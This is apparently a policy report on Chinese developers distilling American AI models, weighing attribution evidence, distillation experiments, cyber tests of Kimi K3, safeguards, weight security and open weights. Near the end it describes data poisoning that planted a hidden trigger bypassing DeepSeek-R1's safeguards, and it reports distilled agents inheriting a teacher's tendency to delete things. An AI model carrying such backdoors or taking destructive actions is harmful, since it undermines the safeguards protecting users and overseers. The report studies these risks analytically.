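The February disclosure has the most evidence about who the customers were. Anthropic compared internet addresses, the technical information attached to requests, and signs that accounts shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same customers on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched information from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions.

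The purpose of a request is harder to establish, because a single distillation request can look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The company became suspicious when coordinated accounts sent variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times, all concerning the same narrow skill. A business processing thousands of similar documents, or a researcher testing a model, may also send repetitive requests. Anthropic did not publish an error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many, if any, of the 16 million exchanges it misclassified.

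Only the Chinese developers know which answers ended up in a training set. They may have thrown away much of what they collected from Claude. They may also have collected much that Anthropic missed, or used other American models more heavily. Anthropic's totals can therefore be too high as a measure of useful training data and too low as a measure of total distillation.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, adds up the February and June claims to get 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. It labels these figures as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. The September advisory is only partly independent confirmation. The agencies may well have intelligence they cannot publish, but they also drew on the companies' disclosures, and the story of MiniMax switching models within 24 hours appears in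 both the advisory and the disclosures.

Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it argued for tighter export controls on chips in the same announcement. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai pointed this out and noted that Anthropic had turned the matter into one of national security. These interests don't make the counts false, but they are a good reason to have an outside auditor examine the logs. So far the public has only Anthropic's description of them.

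### What Chinese documents reveal

Chinese researchers' own papers provide evidence that does not depend on American companies' logs. In July, Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents, some compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. It found that researchers linked to the Chinese military had trained specialised systems on answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models (*Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems*, 2026). The researchers wanted small models that could run locally without the computing power a frontier system needs.

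The larger Reuters review of November, which described the Alibaba and Meituan projects discussed in the previous section, also covered company disclosures, recruitment notices and government papers. According to AsiaOne's version, Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Chinese companies had written software to automate it and employed specialist workers to prepare the training material.

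Such documents are strong evidence that the practice is common, since the researchers themselves name the American models. They are weaker evidence for the agencies' main allegation, because a paper on training a small model to coordinate programming agents, for example, does not show how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

Reuters also looked for instructions from the state. It found Chinese government documents that encourage distillation in general, but none that tell companies to distil American models. In January 2026, for example, eight government agencies published a policy package that supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models to make AI cheaper and easier to use in factories. A manufacturer could follow that guidance by distilling a Chinese model such as Qwen, without using an American one.

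The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers dependent on whoever makes the next breakthrough.

### The Chinese replies

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations in public but been somewhat more accommodating in private. The foreign ministry called the White House's April charge "slander", according to an Ars Technica report summarised in 4o4-ai's *US accuses China of industrial-scale AI theft. China says it's slander*. The foreign and commerce ministries responded similarly to the September advisory.

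At private talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some collection of American models' output could amount to theft of intellectual property, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where the practice did amount to such theft, but made no concrete commitments. Neither the Commerce Department nor China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, responded to Reuters' requests for comment.

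The offer may be less generous than it sounds, because a Chinese regulator could promise to punish theft and still conclude that breaking a contract is not theft. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal, and the American companies' complaint rests largely on their terms of use. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training a competing system without permission.

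The companies have mostly kept quiet. Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded to questions about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's letter. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax also did not answer Bloomberg's emails in the spring, according to *Why China’s Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*.

DeepSeek had already addressed part of the charge in September 2025, when Nature published its R1 paper. It said it had pre-trained V3, the base model for R1, on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately included text generated by OpenAI's models. It conceded that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI models, from which V3 might have learned indirectly. It also told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. These statements contradict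 what OpenAI and the House committee alleged about the original R1, and outsiders cannot determine who is right without the training data. DeepSeek's statements do not cover Claude or any model that DeepSeek trained later.

### Developers outside China

Americans distil other companies' models too. In 2023, Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model to write all 52,000 answers in their Alpaca collection, then trained a Meta model on them. They restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited competing products. Lambert describes using Microsoft cloud credits and millions of hours of supercomputer time to generate training text for Olmo 3, and says that training on text from any model one does not own is arguably distillation.

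Toner told the senators that such academic work is common and that most people in the field consider it legitimate as long as the researchers do not build a commercial competitor. The training method is the same, but the companies in the September advisory compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the agencies also accuse them of evading access rules.

American developers of open models used to worry about these terms. Lambert recalls debating them in 2022 and 2023, before the concern faded during 2024. As of February 2026, he knew of no action against any of the smaller developers. The large American companies face a similar complaint themselves. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

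## How much ability passes to the copy

Anthropic can count the questions that Chinese companies sent to Claude, but it can't tell from those counts how much the companies' models improved. Measuring that requires an experiment by someone who controls both the teacher model and the student model. DeepSeek ran the best-known experiment of this kind when it built R1, using R1 as the teacher.

### DeepSeek's six students

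In the experiment, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on 800,000 samples generated with R1. DeepSeek wanted to show what distillation could do alone, so it left out reinforcement learning, which it expected would have raised the scores substantially. The six models were trained on text, as a model distilled through an API would be, but that text included R1's full reasoning, which most American companies hide.

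The table gives the scores of R1 and its Qwen students in per cent. Size is the number of weights.

| Model | Size | GPQA (science) | AIME 2024 (hard mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 71.5 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 65.9 |
| Student | 32 billion | 62.1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 57.2 |
| Student | 14 billion | 59.1 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 53.1 |
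| Student | 7 billion | 49.1 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 37.6 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 33.8 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 16.9 |

The largest Qwen student came within ten points of its teacher on every test. The smallest kept 86% of R1's score on the easier mathematics but only about a quarter of its score in programming. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. A Llama student with 70 billion weights scored slightly below the 32-billion Qwen student on the hard mathematics, so the choice of base model matters as well as size.

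These scores include whatever the students could already do. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that, before distillation, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 34.9% on GPQA and 8.3% on the 2025 AIME. After fine-tuning on 920 examples from R1, it scored 60.0% and 50.0%. Part of that gain is probably in how the model presents its answers, since a base model often fails to give a clear final answer.

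On GPQA, the model trained on 920 examples scored surprisingly close to the one trained on 800,000. So few examples cannot have taught it much physics or chemistry. It must have learned most of that in pre-training, and it learned from R1's traces to work through a problem at length.

A developer with a strong base model can teach it some skills with very little data, but teaching it hard mathematics, or training a weaker model, takes much more. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared DeepSeek's distilled models with models trained on about a thousand curated reasoning traces. At 32 billion weights, the two scored about the same on GPQA (60.1% for the model trained on the small set and 59.6% for DeepSeek's), but on AIME problems the small-set model scored 36.7% and DeepSeek's scored 83.3%. At 1.5 billion weights, the small-set model was also far behind on GPQA,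 with 17.7% against 40.4%.

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That model scored 55.0% on GPQA and 47.0% on AIME 2024, well below the distilled model of the same size. For a mid-sized model, copying a good teacher's reasoning was cheaper and worked better than learning by trial and error.

### Why imitation disappointed in 2023

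Two years earlier, imitation had looked unpromising. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations people had shared online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of facts, programming and problem-solving, the students did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

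The crowdworkers had been rewarding style. In cases where ChatGPT used a list, the open model used one too only 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards, almost as often as a second answer from ChatGPT did. It also picked up ChatGPT's authoritative tone, without the knowledge to justify it.

Copying still worked for a narrow task. On a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15% after training on general conversations. When the researchers trained it on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers like those in the test, its score rose to 27%, compared with ChatGPT's 31%.

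By the time of R1, the base models were far stronger. The teacher also wrote out its reasoning, whereas ChatGPT's answers in 2023 gave a student little to learn from except the conclusion. DeepSeek also had more data, about 4 billion tokens by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which is more than 25 times the largest set of 2023. The result with 920 examples suggests that the quantity of data mattered least of the three changes.

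Gudibande and colleagues correctly argued that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it already has. They therefore advised open developers to build better base models instead of collecting more imitation data. After Alibaba and others built better base models, imitation began to work.

### When a better teacher stops helping

It seems obvious that a follower should copy the strongest model it can reach. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found that this can backfire. The researchers, from Apple and Oxford, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and fitted a formula to the results. In simplified form it is

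L_S = L_T + g · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses, which measure how badly each predicts real text. N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B and the exponents are constants fitted to the experiments. The factor g grows as the teacher gets better, and it depends on how the teacher compares with the same student trained on the same amount of text without a teacher.

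A larger student or more data shrinks the second term and brings the student closer to its teacher. A better teacher lowers L_T but raises g. Beyond some point, g rises more than L_T falls, and the student gets worse because it can no longer imitate the teacher. This may be related to Guha and colleagues' finding that Alibaba's QwQ was a better teacher than the stronger R1.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training when the teacher already exists, as long as the student's training budget stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. A developer that would have to train a teacher first, and wants only one student, should train the student directly. A Chinese company that copies Claude benefits because Anthropic has already paid for the teacher. But given enough data and chips, ordinary training always produces an equally good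 student. The formula describes pre-training with access to the teacher's probabilities, so it is only a rough guide to copying through an API.

Some experiments have used closed American models as teachers. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a student model with 3 billion weights that trained on outputs from GPT, Claude and Gemini, which showed summaries instead of full reasoning. The student's score rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55% on grade-school mathematics, and from 1% to between 12% and 16% on harder competition problems. A starting score below 1% suggests that the student was not presenting its answers properly, so these gains probably overstate how much mathematics it learned, though the summaries evidently contained something useful.

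*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a test on long tasks in which a student model could consult an outside model during training, receiving only text, but then had to work without help. The student succeeded 59.8% of the time with the full method, 55.4% when it simply imitated the answers it had received, and 52.1% when it learned from its own successful attempts with no outside help. The outside model's advice therefore added 7.7 percentage points over learning from its own successes. This complicates the view that a closed teacher can contribute little once a student has begun to learn from its own attempts.

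### Starting with a tenth of the compute

Chinese developers need any such gain to offset a large disadvantage in compute spending. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, and OpenAI's lead over them was larger still. A better algorithm does not shrink that gap if both sides adopt it, so the poorer company needs a method that helps it more than it helps the richer one. Epoch AI considers distillation the best candidate.

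The evidence is admittedly patchy. Without distillation, a developer would need several times more pre-training compute to match the GPQA scores of R1's students, and a hundred times more or above to match their scores on the easier mathematics test, so it is better not to rely on any single test. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation in that case. OpenAI's distilled "mini" models also seem to be several times smaller than the originals, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The small models often do clearly worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

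Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Suppose a Chinese company has a tenth of an American rival's compute, and distillation lets it reach the same ability with a third of the compute it would otherwise need. The effective gap then falls from tenfold to about 3.3-fold. With a sixfold saving, it would fall to about 1.7-fold.

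Both results assume that the saving applies to everything the company does with its chips. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. If distillation cuts the compute needed to a third for only half of the work, the total falls to two thirds of what it was (a half plus a sixth). That is a 1.5-fold saving overall, which leaves a gap of 6.7-fold. Copying may also spare a company some experiments, but the company has to run others to find out which teacher model and which questions work.

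Epoch AI adds that American companies could keep their best models for themselves or selected customers. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. For a single narrow skill, the reduction in size can be much larger, which matters to a hospital or an arms maker that needs a model for only one task.

### Is distillation the main reason China caught up?

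An American official familiar with the July talks in Chengdu told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, AsiaOne reported. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI inferred something similar from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns. They also say that distillation shortened development times and cut costs, but they publish no measurement of either.

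CNAS argues more carefully that the accused companies are competent, well funded and in fierce competition, so distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it brought them no return. This gives good reason to think that distillation helps, but little reason to think it is the main thing that helps, because it is so cheap. By the estimate in the previous section, all the tokens that Moonshot and MiniMax took from Claude would cost $6 million to $16 million at current prices. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would pay that for a modest improvement.

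CNAS also cites Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who has said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread. China has only a small industry selling expert-written training data and practice environments, and CNAS infers from this that Chinese developers may be getting this material from American models instead.

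Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils, explains this differently. American developers pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge calls this distilling from humans. China has plenty of experts who could do the same work, but asking a model is far cheaper and less trouble. On this account, losing access to Claude would raise Chinese companies' costs but not stop them.

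Like Lambert, Millidge thinks most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning. The best evidence for this is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from its V3 base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to imitate. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it reached 75.8% on GPQA, more than the finished R1, although its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

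R1-Zero is imperfect evidence because DeepSeek concedes that V3's pre-training data included some web pages written by OpenAI's models. The method also depends on a strong base model. DeepSeek first tried it on models of 7 and 16 billion weights and got no meaningful improvement on AIME. At 32 billion, the method did worse than distillation. A company with a very large base model can apparently do without a teacher's reasoning. Several Chinese companies have such a model, but most countries do not, so they would probably depend on a teacher more than China does.

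The two sides also disagree about dates. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 appeared too late to have affected Kimi K3 or Z.AI's GLM-5.2. The NSA, CISA and FBI state that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Both accounts could be partly right, since Moonshot might have added some of the data too late in training for it to matter much. Neither side has published when Moonshot collected the data or finished training, which one would need to know to settle the question. The agencies' matching of teacher models to students deserves some caution, because their list of teachers for DeepSeek's R1 includes models newer than the original R1.

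Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. These sources may not be neutral, but neither are the American officials, who want to restrict the companies.

### The experiment nobody outside can run

Test scores cannot settle the dispute. CNAS notes, for example, that Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than on abstract puzzles. One would expect this if programming is easier to distil, but also if Chinese companies had copied nothing and concentrated their limited chips on the skills that customers pay for.

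A direct test would be to train the same Chinese base model twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the base model nor the company's training data, and the distilled answers are spread across the logs of several American providers. CNAS estimates that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It suggests smaller controlled experiments instead, though their results might not hold for the largest models.

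Such an experiment should have a third arm, in which the student learns from the best open-weight model or from the company's own earlier models. A company that lost access to Claude would turn to those for synthetic data. If a student taught by Claude beat a student with no teacher by ten points, but beat a student taught by Qwen by only two, Claude's answers would be worth two points to the company, not ten. Lambert expects this substitution to become easier as open-weight models improve.

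On the evidence so far, distillation has probably saved Chinese developers a good deal of time and compute, especially in areas where they had little data of their own. The stronger claim that it is the main reason they caught up lacks support, and is hard to reconcile with R1-Zero and the amount of reinforcement learning these companies now do themselves.

### What Kimi K3 did not pick up

If Chinese companies rely on American models' answers, their own models should be weakest at tasks American companies' models refuse to help with, such as attacking computer systems. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested this ability in Moonshot's newly released Kimi K3 and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

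The first test used 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In the final stage, the model must make the target run any code the attacker chooses. The American models did this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 did it for none.

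The second test simulated a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack took 32 steps, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 did complete the attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best American models.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the weak scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacking software, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of such attacks. The institutes had switched off such filters on the American models, so they measured abilities that ordinary customers could hardly reach, let alone copy. A model trained on Claude's answers might therefore learn to program well without learning to write attacks.

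Other explanations fit as well. Moonshot may have used its chips for ordinary programming because it sells better. Writing attacks may also require long reinforcement learning in realistic environments, which is expensive however the model was first trained. And any follower will trail the leaders on their newest skills, whether or not it copies. A better test would compare Kimi K3 with American models on equally difficult security tasks, some that the filters block and some that they allow. If the gap were much wider on the blocked tasks, the case for distillation would be stronger, although Moonshot's priorities could still explain part of the difference.

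The low average is also only partly reassuring. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, and an attacker can try more than once. If the true rate were 10%, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the institutes conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it initial access.

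### Whether safeguards survive copying

American companies train their models to decline harmful requests and run separate filters on questions and answers. Copying affects these two safeguards differently.

Trained behaviour can also pass to a student. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that students of ChatGPT produced less toxic text because they had picked up its habit of declining requests. Bad habits can pass on too. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports on students of an AI agent that was prone to deleting things. In one setting, the students deleted things 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% before distillation. The rate varied from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs, but the effect also appeared in larger models.

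*Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment with pairs of teachers, one more willing than the other to accept harm to complete a task. Students generally shifted towards their teacher's attitude while they learned the task. This happened even when they saw none of the teacher's text and received only its scores for their own answers. However, the choice of teacher made no consistent difference on two standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. So a student of a cautious American model may become more cautious in its work without reliably learning what to refuse. A company that collects only programming answers would also get few refusals to train on, and could delete those.

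A copy does not include the provider's filters, whether it is made from the model's answers or its weights, because the filters are separate software on the provider's machines. DeepSeek's own service checks each question against a list of sensitive terms and sends suspicious conversations to its V3 model for review, after which the service can withdraw the reply. The company tested its models with and without this filter on 1,120 questions about crime, discrimination and other sensitive subjects.

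| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% |

Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model in the first row. The figures for the American models reflect whatever filters their makers apply, so a fair comparison of online services uses the second row, where R1 does about as well as Claude and o1.

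A developer may also choose weak safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the institutes' tests, whereas the public versions of the American models have filters against such requests. This difference may reflect Moonshot's decisions more than any loss in copying.

A government that adopts a copied model will therefore have to provide much of the protection itself. DeepSeek recommends that anyone who offers R1 as a service build a filter like its own. In DeepSeek's tests, the filter removed two thirds of the unsafe answers, but with the filter on, R1 refused more than a quarter of the questions.

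## Stolen weights, published weights and shared know-how

Distillation approximates a model, whereas a thief who took the weights would have the model itself, including abilities that the owner's filters keep from customers. A thief could also take models that nobody outside the company can query. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2" for programming and other work. Anthropic said it did not intend to release the model, so no API customer can distil it.

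### What a thief would have

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, lists only two things a thief would need besides the weights. The first is computing power to run the model, which the report estimates would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $5,000 for a billion. The second is the model's architecture, or the layout of the network, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

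A thief who steals a model gets only one version, and has to steal again or do its own research to keep up when the owner trains a better one. But the thief could also use the stolen model as a teacher for its own models, with access to the probabilities and full reasoning that an API hides. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), adds that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. So a stolen model could still be useful for training after better models exist.

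A government would gain most from stealing a model if it could not get the model's abilities lawfully. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. OpenAI strengthened its protections against misuse, but a thief would run the model on machines that OpenAI cannot monitor. The open-weight Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models in July's cybersecurity tests. An intelligence agency therefore has a much stronger reason to steal a frontier model than a health ministry does, because the ministry can download a model that is adequate for its needs.

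It is unclear whether any state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told a House committee in April that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal them. The claim comes from an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI. Eight months after that report, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft. RAND counts one or arguably two leaks of leading models, citing cases at Meta and the French company Mistral. A government that had stolen a model would presumably hide the fact, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has done so.

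### How well companies could resist a state

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels according to which attackers each would probably stop. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders such as disgruntled employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored hackers. The top countries can carry out more than 100 of these operations a year. Level 5 is meant for the few operations that the most capable states give top priority.

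RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible". Weights are safest on a network with no outside connection, but a model that serves paying customers has to be online. The 32 experts RAND interviewed agreed on the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

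Anthropic's own statements show that a leading company is still far from level 5. In May 2025, the company put a security standard called ASL-3 into force. That month, it also excluded all insiders who were sophisticated or working under a foreign state's influence from the threats that the standard had to cover. Its policy at the time still promised that the next standard would protect weights from states. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review of company policies, found no other company with that aim and judged that Anthropic was not on track to meet it. In February, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the strongest safeguards in its earlier plans "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action", and cited RAND's verdict on level 5.

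By mid-2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, frontier companies were at roughly level 3, although Anthropic had adopted at least one level 4 measure. The essay also lists several recent lapses at Anthropic, the most serious of which was outsiders' use of the company's Mythos Preview model without permission. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors had obtained an API key, and nobody took any weights.

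Companies have tightened their security since then. OpenAI protected weights more strongly in its work on Astra, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, largely to measure how much the restrictions would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the physical security these environments would need. Anthropic aims for high protection against "most attackers" but says it cannot promise a specific level against future attackers.

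A first detailed standard for level 5 data centres, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), appeared in May. But a standard does not give a company the means to meet it, and many experts now look to governments for help. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank possible measures. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important. Several of the paper's contributors work for firms that sell AI security services, so its recommendations on audits and testing should be treated with caution. These contributors would gain much less from a deterrence strategy, since only a government can threaten another government with consequences.

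### Published weights and second-hand distillation

Most countries could not carry out the kind of operation that levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop. They also have little need to, because they can lawfully run and adapt open-weight models. On its *Kimi-K2.5* page, for example, NVIDIA describes the Moonshot model as ready for commercial use.

If Moonshot trained its models partly on Claude's answers, some of Claude's abilities may pass to anyone who builds on Moonshot's models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the American investment firm Sequoia Capital, points out that Western companies can lawfully train their own models on Chinese ones, and so learn indirectly from American models. The firm cites a report that Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% two years earlier.

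The clearest example is Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines. The company released it in July 2026 under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use and modification, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Thinking Machines pre-trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then began post-training by fine-tuning it on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. This fine-tuning used a small fraction of the compute, while most went into reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

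The company published these scores, in per cent, for Inkling, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading public model.

| Model | GPQA Diamond (science) | Humanity's Last Exam, text only (expert questions) | SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | FORTRESS (safe responses to harmful requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 87.2 | 29.7 | 54.3 | 78.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.9 | 29.4 | 50.7 | 54.1 |
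| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6 | 53.3 | 80.0 | 96.0 |

Inkling roughly matched Kimi K2.5 on the two knowledge tests, did slightly better in programming and was much more cautious, but it was still far behind Claude. A student model that also learns from its own attempts can evidently outperform one of its teachers.

Nobody has measured how much of Claude reached Inkling through Kimi, if any did. The American agencies named Kimi K2 and K3 as students of American models, but not K2.5. According to NVIDIA's page, Moonshot made K2.5 by further pre-training K2's base model. K2.5 would therefore have inherited anything that base model learned from American models' answers, but not necessarily what K2 learned from them only in post-training. Sequoia Capital says Kimi's exact contribution is irrelevant. Thinking Machines could lawfully learn from a Chinese model, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the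 equivalent use of GPT or Claude.

Licences differ, so a country that wants to sell services or train new models has to check what each one allows. Even a generous licence covers only the version it comes with and does not oblige the developer to publish the next one. Sequoia Capital notes that products using a Chinese model would keep working if developers stopped releasing new versions, but would fall behind. It cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, although they have announced no final policy.

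Companies also switch between open and closed releases for commercial reasons. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in 2024, but by this spring Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Baidu, by contrast, was committed to closed models until it released ERNIE 4.5 with open weights, and it gave DeepSeek's success as a reason for the change.

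A country that adopts somebody else's weights also cannot know everything they contain. Mahmood describes a researcher who planted text in public code repositories, guessing that AI companies would train on it. DeepSeek did, and the researcher could then use a hidden trigger to bypass R1's safeguards. In a separate experiment, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant such a trigger in a model with 13 billion weights. Ordinary testing may never set off these triggers. Sequoia Capital considers the risk unacceptable for defence and critical infrastructure, though it does not allege that any Chinese model contains a deliberately planted trigger.

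### Know-how

Good methods reduce the compute a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer using methods a year out of date would need nearly three times as much compute for the same result.

Know-how also stays useful for longer than a single model does, because a developer can apply a better training method to every model it trains afterwards. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, and others possibly for years.

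Some know-how is stolen. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to Mahmood, Ding had taken more than two thousand pages, including information on how Google runs its AI data centres, to benefit China's national AI programme. But much know-how spreads without any crime, through papers, conversations and job changes.

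A new product can also reveal the most important fact about a method, that it works, so rivals know the effort is worth making. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners broke the four-minute barrier soon after the first one did.

One of Epoch AI's two examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. The other is reasoning models. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and several companies released similar models within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

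AlphaFold 2 is the clearer example, because OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek also distilled OpenAI's models. Still, DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning without worked examples, so knowing that the approach could succeed may have been more useful to DeepSeek than any of o1's answers.

These spillovers also weaken one argument about distillation. Mahmood points out that Chinese models have consistently stayed a few months behind American ones, and argues that independent research would be very unlikely to produce such a steady lag. Shared know-how could also produce it, because Chinese developers learn from each American release what to try next. Epoch AI tentatively suggests another explanation, that the compute gap has stayed about the same.

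Epoch AI doubts that know-how alone could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. Leaders also gain know-how from others by reading the academic literature and hiring researchers from poorer institutions. Thinking Machines largely followed DeepSeek-V3 in designing part of Inkling's network.

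For a country with few chips, methods for post-training and using finished models are more promising than the recipe for a frontier training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that these methods need relatively few resources and could let a small team get much more out of a published model.

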